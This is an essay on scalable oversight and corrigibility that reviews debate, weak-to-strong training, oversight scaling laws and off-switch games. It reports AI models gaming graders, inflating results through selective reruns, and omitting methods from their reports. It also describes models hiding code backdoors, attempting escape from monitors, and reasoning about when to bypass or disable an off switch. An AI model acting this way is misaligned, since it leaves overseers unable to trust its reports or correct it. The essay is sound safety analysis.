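*Confirmation bias* also casts doubt on the 2022 Anthropic experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. A new analysis of the data found that, on the factual questions, people who continued the conversation past one exchange were less likely to be right. They may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy is reasonable on an exam, but it becomes less effective as AI systems learn things that only people used to know.

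The same paper describes a new experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered one question on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The participants first answered alone and then questioned an OpenAI language model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

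| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The model's help made people much more accurate, but they would have done better to copy its answers. More worryingly, only 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) were right on the question the model got wrong, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

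Good questioning sometimes worked. In 40 of those 72 conversations, people drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced together the right answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model simply changed its answer. Reading arguments for both sides also helped on the questions the model got wrong, but it didn't clearly raise accuracy overall and made people's stated confidence less reliable.

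In a second experiment, people searched the internet to check long answers from GPT-4. Their research made them more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Some also had GPT-4's advice on how to check its answers, which gave them no overall advantage. These models are now far out of date, but newer ones are probably more persuasive when they are wrong.

### The ignorant client

All of these methods depend on someone asking the right question. John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that people who hand alignment research to an AI probably won't ask it. He compares them to a client who asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, which is impossible to draw.

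An ignorant client may misunderstand the expert's answer. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague inspects the model's inner workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss, relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them, decides to trust the answer, and none of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan will work.

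The client may also choose the wrong expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham on why companies struggle to make beautiful products by hiring great designers. Graham says that someone without taste can't recognise a good designer from a portfolio, and that prizes often go to whoever is fashionable. Developers face the same difficulty when they train an AI on human ratings. If raters can't tell expert alignment research from a confident imitation, training may well reward the imitation.

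Worst of all, the client may not discover that anything has gone wrong. Engineers usually improve a design by seeing how it fails and fixing it, but they can't do this if they believe the design worked.

Wentworth thinks better interfaces could help a little. He tells a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But designing such an interface also takes expertise, because the designer has to know which mistakes people will make. He would rather the clients learned more about alignment themselves. Even partial knowledge should help, since a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be somewhat more likely to notice the mistake in Wentworth's example.

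A review published with the post answers that it is easier to check an idea than to come up with one. If that were mostly false, arguing about ideas in public would be useless, and a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer thinks cautious developers could benefit from an AI's proposals by taking small steps and thinking hard about each one. But the reviewer concedes that developers could train an AI to give clear and honest explanations on problems they understand, and still not know whether it would do the same for alignment research. The reviewer also concedes that a reckless company might ask its AI for a plan, get a reckless one, and follow it.

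Everyday life seems to favour the reviewer, because people often delegate work they don't understand and it usually turns out well. A defender of Wentworth's position can reply that the client does very little of the checking. A homeowner's extension stays up partly because building codes specify the loads it must bear, and an inspector who understands the codes looks at the plans. A client who knows nothing about construction can rely on those standards and on other experts. For AI systems much more capable than people, nobody has written comparable standards, and no inspectors have experience of such systems.

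This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't mean every client has to become an expert. Someone who couldn't prove that Freivalds' test works can still use it, so one person's insight has helped everyone who has used the test. Lean is similar. But there must be enough experts to write good tests before the systems being tested become too capable.

Prover-estimator debate also partly addresses Wentworth's worry about unnoticed failure. If the prover can't find sound and stable arguments, the theory predicts that its average reward will fall below a known level. Developers could then see from the rewards that training hadn't worked. But this relies on all the theory's assumptions, including that the human's final judgements are right.

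### Checking AI research

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that AI systems have made the most progress in research where success is easy to verify. More open-ended research needs better-informed judges. In one evaluation, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help on two such papers, but the authors rejected both results. Unlike these judges, the overseer of a more capable agent won't have already done the work.

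Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a similar test by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers gave 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to each of two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They then compared the results with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

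Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after equal training time and excluded gains that came from violating the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points too high. Records of the models' reasoning show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model in training. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out.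 Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the models meant to cheat or were confused, but the practical problem for an overseer is much the same either way. They conclude that people would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. A rule that agents must report every run would easily catch this trick, and a client who knew no statistics could enforce the rule, but someone had to know enough about training to look for the trick.

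Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched for the name in the code it was given, but it never mentioned SDPO in its report. The researchers recognised the method because they had chosen it for the comparison. A client who had never heard of SDPO could easily have believed that Astra had invented something new.

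## Training by a weaker supervisor, and how the size of the gap matters

Some work has no easy check, so an overseer may have to judge it knowing that some of her judgements are wrong. She can still train the agent on those judgements and hope it learns what she was aiming at instead of copying her mistakes. Similarly, a piano teacher with stiff fingers describes how a passage should sound, sometimes badly, and her pupil plays it better than she can.

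Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried this at OpenAI with a weak AI model in place of the human overseer and a much stronger model in place of the agent. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it answer new questions. Many of its answers are wrong.
2. Train a much larger model on the small model's answers.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it does with a perfect teacher.

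The score from the third step is the *ceiling*. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means that the student in the second step does better than its teacher. The researchers measured how much better with this formula:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 80%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points, for a score of two thirds. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the student's accuracy. A student with a fairly high score can still make many errors; this one is wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as it would be with a perfect teacher.

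Burns and colleagues tested models on 22 sets of language questions, a collection of chess puzzles, and the task of predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a weak teacher sorts 1,000 film reviews into positive and negative and gets 400 wrong at random. The student can already tell praise from complaint because of its earlier training on other text. That distinction matches 600 of the teacher's labels, and no other simple rule matches more, so the student learns it and may then sort new reviews almost perfectly. The teacher has only shown the student which of its existing abilities to use, much as a therapist who can't follow a mathematician's work can still get her to apply her own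 reasoning to her fears.

Now suppose the teacher labels a review positive whenever it contains the word "great". It mislabels "Great, another sequel" and every other sarcastic review that uses the word. The teacher's rule matches all 1,000 labels, while the true distinction between positive and negative reviews matches fewer. A capable student can easily learn the teacher's rule, and training rewards it for doing so.

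Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's mistakes depend on the question, which makes them harder to deal with than random ones. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about human raters. So the teacher's accuracy matters less than whether its mistakes form a pattern the student can easily learn.

One remedy was to reward the student for being confident, which let it keep its own answer when it strongly disagreed with the teacher. With this reward, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language questions, up from about half. For chess puzzles, the best method was to have the weak model teach a slightly stronger one, which then taught a stronger one still.

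Letting the student overrule its teacher makes good sense for questions of fact, where the student probably knows more, but less sense for questions about what the teacher wants. For example, if a town's engineer is confident that the council ought to want a taller flood wall, her confidence is no reason for the council to defer to her.

The students also did worst on the task that most resembles real alignment work, which was predicting which answers people prefer. They recovered much less of the gap there than on the other tasks. Developers often train a model to make these predictions and then use them to train their AI assistants. None of the researchers' remedies worked well on every task.

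Burns and colleagues give two reasons why a superhuman AI might be harder for people to train than GPT-4 was for a GPT-2-level model. First, GPT-4 may never have learned what mistakes a much weaker model makes, but an AI trained on human writing will have learned human mistakes very well and could easily copy them. Second, GPT-4's training data included many examples of people doing these tasks properly. Nobody has written examples of superhuman work, so the ability to do it may be harder to draw out.

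The experiments also tested only whether the students answered correctly. A student could understand exactly the task it was being trained to do and still pursue something else when it was not being graded.

### When AI looks for the training method

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI systems improve on these methods. Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Their student was a small open Qwen model, and their teacher was another Qwen model about an eighth of its size.

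The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could run experiments, share findings with the others on a forum, and submit ideas to a server that returned a score. After five days and a total of 800 hours of work, the copies had recovered 97% of the gap. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour for each copy.

The copies did best when the researchers gave each one a different, rather vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's inner workings. Without different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. Making them follow a fixed sequence of planning and coding badly hurt their progress. When left alone, they tended to try an idea with a small test before committing to a big experiment. An overseer who knows less about the work than her agents may therefore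 do better to give them different starting points than to tell them how to proceed.

The methods did not always work elsewhere. The copies had developed them on chat tasks, and the researchers then tried the two best methods on mathematics and programming:

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| **Best method** | 94% of gap recovered | 47% of gap recovered |
| **Second-best method** | 75% of gap recovered | Made the student worse |

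The best method brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers used it to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Anthropic cautions that this was a single early trial with a simple way of scoring, but also says that the copies tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they had.

Some copies also cheated. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In programming, where the student had to predict whether code was correct, a copy found that it could run the code to get the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

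They could catch them because they understood the task and the server held the correct answers. The 97% also depends on those answers. Nine very capable agents spent 800 hours improving a score that could be calculated, whereas weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers. A method that scores well where people can check it may still work where they can't, but the weak result on Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason not to assume so. Anthropic suggests that evaluating experiments could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, and that AI systems may eventually produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

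### Rating overseers and agents like chess players

The distance between teacher and student was whatever the researchers chose, and a method that works across a small gap could fail across a large one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how the chance of successful oversight depends on the size of the gap. They borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results against one another. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the agent's is *A*, then:

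chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

When the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins 9% of games, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91%.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another. In *Mafia*, five villagers try to work out which of the six players is secretly killing them. In *Debate*, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the agents. In *Backdoor Code*, one model hides a harmful function in a program, and another inspects the code. In *Wargames*, an AI at an imaginary company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

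The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as the agent trying to get past the overseer. They compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in each role to stay flat until its general ability reached some minimum, then rise steadily with that ability, and finally level off at a maximum.

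A counting game shows why greater capability can stop helping. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a total that starts at zero, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who goes first and adds 1 can always reach 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the other player does. A child who knows this and goes first can beat any opponent, including a superintelligent one. Freivalds' test for matrix products gives the overseer a similar advantage.

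Results from the four oversight games were less consistent. In Mafia, more capable models were better at both deceiving and detecting deception, but detection improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability while the agents' results stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

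### Chains of overseers

An overseer may not have to bridge the whole gap in one step. A person could oversee an AI slightly more capable than herself, then use that AI to oversee a more capable one, as the models did with the chess puzzles. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

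Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points, so that the overseer wins 91% of the time against an agent of equal general ability. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. An agent that is 400 points more capable than the overseer then cancels the overseer's advantage, and a single step of oversight succeeds 50% of the time.

One intermediate overseer splits the gap into two steps of 200, each of which leaves the weaker party with an advantage of 200. Each step succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82.3% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. With four steps, all four succeed 52% of the time.

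Adding an overseer to the chain makes every gap smaller but adds another step that can fail. Even an overseer as capable as the agent it oversees loses 9% of these games, so a very long chain will almost certainly fail at some step.

The best length depends on how much the game favours the overseer. For a total gap of 400 points, the chances of success are:

| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
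|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| **400 points** | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| **800 points** | 91% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

When the game gives the overseer no advantage, adding intermediate overseers makes things worse. When the game favours the overseer very strongly, Engels and colleagues' equations imply that each step should cross about 174 points, so a wider gap needs a longer chain. But the third row suggests that a developer who can do either should put more effort into finding a game that favours the overseer than into adding intermediate overseers.

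This simplified model treats the steps as independent, although the agent in one step becomes the overseer in the next. An agent that hid its aims from its own overseer could deliberately approve a successor that shared them, and the rest of the chain would then be worthless even if it scored well. The model also assumes that an agent beaten by its overseer at one of these games is then fit to oversee others.

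Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their four games to estimate how often the best chain would succeed when the final agent was 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| **Debate** | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor Code** | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is the safest. Success in every game becomes rarer as the gap widens further.

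Even a far better record might not be good enough. American regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. If developers repeat a risky step with each new AI system, the chance of avoiding disaster shrinks each time. With a 1% risk per step, they would have only an even chance of completing 69 steps without a disaster.

The game results don't show that real oversight would fail this often. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model playing at escape may have little idea how to escape for real. A person would have found many of the backdoors obvious. People also have no Chatbot Arena rating, so we can't use the figures to work out how large a gap between people and AI would be safe. The figures do show that the size of a safe gap varies a great deal with the task, and that a developer could measure it for a particular task before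 relying on oversight.

### Whether AI supervisors keep pace

A chain of overseers is based on the assumption that each one is weaker than the agent it oversees. In a Slack discussion in December 2022, Paul Christiano argued that an AI supervisor might be no less capable than the agent it supervises. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, disagreed.

Christiano described a simple arrangement in which an AI proposes plans and people rate some of them. A supervising AI helps the people by answering questions, such as how turning on a machine would change a room's temperature. Training rewards the planner for plans that people rate highly with the supervisor's help, and rewards the supervisor for answers that people judge accurate.

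Alfour asked what would happen if the supervisor could assess plans only a day ahead, and the planner then became able to plan years ahead. The planner might propose something that looked fine over the next day but proved disastrous later, and the supervisor would approve it.

Christiano asked how the planner would learn to plan years ahead without the supervisor learning the same thing. In his arrangement, both are parts of one neural network and learn from the same data. If the planner consults a calculator, the supervisor sees the result too. Alfour suggested the planner might try ten techniques from the internet and find that the tenth worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would also learn from those experiments and could use what it learned to understand the planner's proposals.

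This is a good answer to Alfour's example, because it removes the gap in knowledge. But a supervisor that knows about a danger may still fail to mention it. Christiano said his research focused on cases where the planner understands a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers. The people who grade those answers are weaker teachers, like the small models in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Their grades might train the network to report what it knows, or to say whatever people find believable.

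Alfour then raised a different worry, that an AI that takes notes, uses tools and builds other systems gradually becomes part of a larger system, and much of the thinking may happen outside the network that people trained. The larger system might drift towards other goals without the AI noticing. Christiano agreed that an AI with even a pencil and paper can think in ways the network alone can't, and that such a system could in principle set out to disempower people without the network representing that goal. He accepted that neither studying a network's inner workings nor training on human ratings would do much about this.

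But Christiano thought that if aligning an AI is hard only because it will build another AI that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why aligning the next one is hard. He compared the situation to people before the invention of writing. Writing may have changed what their descendants valued, but the descendants had a long time to deal with that and were better placed to do so. Alfour answered that AI systems will change much faster. Christiano replied that they will also get better at solving such problems faster.

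Alfour expected AI systems to become dangerous before they became good at alignment, though neither he nor Christiano could show which would happen first. Christiano suggested that developers could train the systems to work on alignment from the start, perhaps for 10% of their time. They also disagreed about how much developers can learn in advance. Christiano thought people could almost certainly study in the laboratory how AI systems cheat to earn rewards. Alfour doubted that an AI's good behaviour there would tell them much about its behaviour in the world.

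If Christiano is right, oversight depends on developers noticing trouble and taking the time to fix it. He expected concern about AI to delay its development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one or two years in a typical scenario that ends badly.

### Limiting the gap

Developers could also stop the gap from growing faster than their ability to oversee AI. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the first limit would depend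 on whether people could still monitor what AI models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen if they didn't.

OpenAI's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words in a text before seeing each one. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, meaning that on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, and call it *loss*.

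Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He says that most of a model's intelligence comes from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they help its competitors see where it stands.

Many people welcomed this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who devised the analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a company, as calling perplexity a natural thing to build limits around.

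A colleague of hers at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, argued that perplexity is a much better guide than computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of it.

Comparing perplexity between labs is harder. Models read text in pieces called *tokens*, and each lab divides text differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while another splits it into 80 longer tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well. The second model's perplexity is 4^(100/80), or about 5.7, so it looks worse. Labs could correct for this by measuring prediction per character, but Mowshowitz notes that differences in training methods and data also affect the scores.

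A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit on perplexity could have left most of OpenAI's progress in those years unrestricted. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving quickly again.

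In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures. But he points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica picks out two of them. A limit based on loss would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and labs could use the time spent waiting at the limit to find better ways to train models.

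The point about reinforcement learning seems the most important for oversight. During this training, o3 increasingly acted to satisfy its grader over its developers when the two conflicted. A limit on perplexity could therefore slow the growth of the capability gap but encourage labs to use training that widens the aim gap.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Downloadable models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best downloadable models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If that held everywhere, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading labs' private models, and it might be too low if labs under a limit put all their effort into the later stages of training.

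Halving the speed could still help overseers who need time. But a lab would have to know where to stop, and it can't work that out from perplexity alone. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's figures that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Perplexity also doesn't measure the gap between a model and people, which differs from task to task.

OpenAI's condition that people must still be able to monitor the models comes closer to what an overseer needs to know. Labs could test it much as Engels and colleagues tested their games, by measuring how often overseers catch an agent that is trying to get past them, and could stop building more capable agents when the rate falls below an agreed level. The agent would have to try its hardest, because if it let itself be caught, its overseers would look better than they were and the lab would go on to build something more capable.

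## Whether the agent lets itself be corrected

If a lab's overseers stop catching what a dangerous agent does, the lab can switch it off or retrain it, but only if the agent allows this. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to resist. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. It has a reason to protect its off switch even if it doesn't fear death, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

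### Corrigibility, obedience and shared values

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and keeps its overseer informed and in control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the best-known definition, which Nate Soares and three colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents usually have reasons to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. Under this definition, the creators decide what counts as a correction.

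Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify what they want, and stay in effective control of their resources.

Accepting correction is different from obedience. A bookkeeper can follow every instruction and still not tell her employer that the firm will run out of money in March. Another might disobey by refusing to forge an invoice, but leave her employer in control by saying so openly and handing over the accounts if she is replaced.

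Accepting correction is also different from sharing the overseer's values. A devoted surgeon who is sure an operation is necessary might lie to a frightened patient to get consent. The operation may help, but if the surgeon is wrong, the lie has taken away the patient's chance to refuse it. Christiano warns that an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves the values it shares with its overseer could become an adversary if their values differed even slightly.

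*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two ways for developers to succeed. They could build a "sovereign" AI that is so good nobody would want to stop it, or a corrigible one that people can stop when it goes wrong. Since nobody realistically expects to build a good sovereign on the first try, developers need corrigibility at least until they have fixed their mistakes.

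### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason an agent might want to leave its off switch alone. Their robot wants whatever is good for its overseer but isn't sure what that is. It can act without permission, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the overseer can let it go ahead or switch it off.

For example, a household robot is considering throwing out some boxes in the attic. Throwing them out is worth +10 to the overseer if they are junk, which the robot thinks is 70% likely, and −20 if they hold letters she wants to keep. Switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot asks, and the overseer always judges correctly, she lets it throw out the junk and stops it from throwing out the letters, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

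Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a robot, asking an overseer who never errs is at least as good as acting alone. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain which. This depends on the robot treating the overseer's decision as evidence about what she wants. If lightning switched the robot off, it would learn nothing about the boxes, because the overseer would not have made that decision.

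Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether or not the boxes are junk. Asking is then worth:

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 20 = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. The robot should therefore defer to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss. But this changes quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

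| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking a perfect overseer | Asking is better if the overseer errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| **80%** | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| **90%** | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| **95%** | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| **99%** | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Asking is worse than acting alone only when the overseer wrongly refuses, which loses the robot 10. If she wrongly approves, the robot does what it would have done anyway. A robot that is 95% confident would therefore do better to bypass an overseer who saves every letter but also keeps one box of junk in eight. It has more reason to avoid this cautious overseer than a useless one who approves everything, because it would lose nothing by asking the useless one.

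Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who mostly errs when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot has, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Sometimes a robot should ignore its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a much more capable agent might decide that none of its overseers is any fitter to switch it off than a toddler is.

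As an agent learns more about what its overseer wants, its uncertainty gives it less reason to defer. Developers could try to keep the agent uncertain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was less confident than its evidence justified was also less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

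In the original game, the overseer knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It proves that an agent that knows everything its overseer knows never needs to ask, even if the overseer is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing.

An agent may also do better by acting alone when each party knows something the other doesn't. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

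| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code would do more harm than good on average, and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

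The assistant could solve this by telling her which type of code it has. She can then make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, and the assistant can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer if it can tell the overseer everything it has observed. In practice, an agent that has read a million documents can't do this, because nobody would have time to listen.

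Partial remedies can reduce the person's control. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which letting the agent say a little more, or giving the person more information, made it best for the agent to ask less often. In one case, telling the person her exact version number instead of only its first digit raised the average result from 1 to 1.33, but it also led the agent to run one type of code without asking. Someone who values control for its own sake would have to give up some of that gain to keep the agent asking.

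### Fully updated deference

The attic robot might have other ways to find out what its overseer wants. It could disable its off switch, read her diaries until it knew which boxes mattered, and then decide. If this always gave it the right answer, its expected value would be 7, compared with 7 − 1.3 = 5.7 for asking an overseer who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer's decision is the only source of information about what she wants in their game, and that an agent with other sources might disable the switch first and learn later.

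An agent that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

This would do little harm if the agent always learned the right thing. The Astral Codex Ten post imagines an AI that has wrongly concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them for the colour and carries on. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask but no reason to accept being switched off.

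Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied in the same post that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the beginning. He added that an AI that wanted to stay on and keep observing would also have to consider whether people might object, for instance because it was using scarce resources, and if so it should ask. He also said that if the AI's final idea of human values were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far better than they could manage alone.

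Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop asking before it is certain, once it expects that further evidence isn't worth collecting. He also thinks any rule people can now write down for learning human values would end up far from those values, not 0.1% away. If someone did find a perfect rule, the AI would be a good sovereign, but it still wouldn't let people change the rule.

The post concludes that they disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong idea of human values that nobody could correct. For example, suppose the attic robot is convinced that 95% of the things it wants to throw out are junk, and nothing can change its mind. In fact only 70% are, and its overseer, who decides correctly every time, refuses the other 30%. The robot expected her to refuse 5%. It can explain the extra refusals only by concluding that she decides wrongly about 28% of the time, since 0.95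 × 0.28 + 0.05 × 0.72 is about 0.30. That is far above the 9.5% limit, so the robot stops asking her.

A robot that could doubt its own 95% figure would learn from her refusals instead. So Russell's argument seems sound for an agent whose starting assumptions don't rule out the truth. But people most need an off switch when they have given the agent the wrong assumptions, and that is when its uncertainty protects them least.

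Ryan Carey came to a similar conclusion in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), named after the theory behind the off-switch game. He wants a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for people to verify rigorously. It should be able to override the rest of the system, which should have a slight incentive to keep it and none to remove it, even if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. He thinks such a system is feasible.

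### Christiano's basin of attraction

Christiano would avoid this problem by giving the agent a different reason to switch off. His agent acts on what the overseer wants in the short term, which includes stopping when she presses the button, whether or not the agent concludes that its plan was bad.

The agent also doesn't have to understand the overseer very well. Christiano argues that predicting whether people would object to being lied to is easy compared with inventing a clever deception, so an agent capable of the deception should be able to predict the objection. He expects that prediction to become easier as agents become more capable.

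He then claims, more ambitiously, that a roughly corrigible agent will help its overseer make it more corrigible. Most agents would prefer their successors to share their goals, including any they have by mistake. But a corrigible agent that slightly misunderstands what its overseer wants still knows that she would like it to understand her better, so it will help her correct the misunderstanding and build successors that understand her better.

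Christiano argues that developers don't have to describe human values exactly, as long as the first agent is close enough for its errors to shrink. He calls this a broad "basin of attraction" and compares such an agent to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

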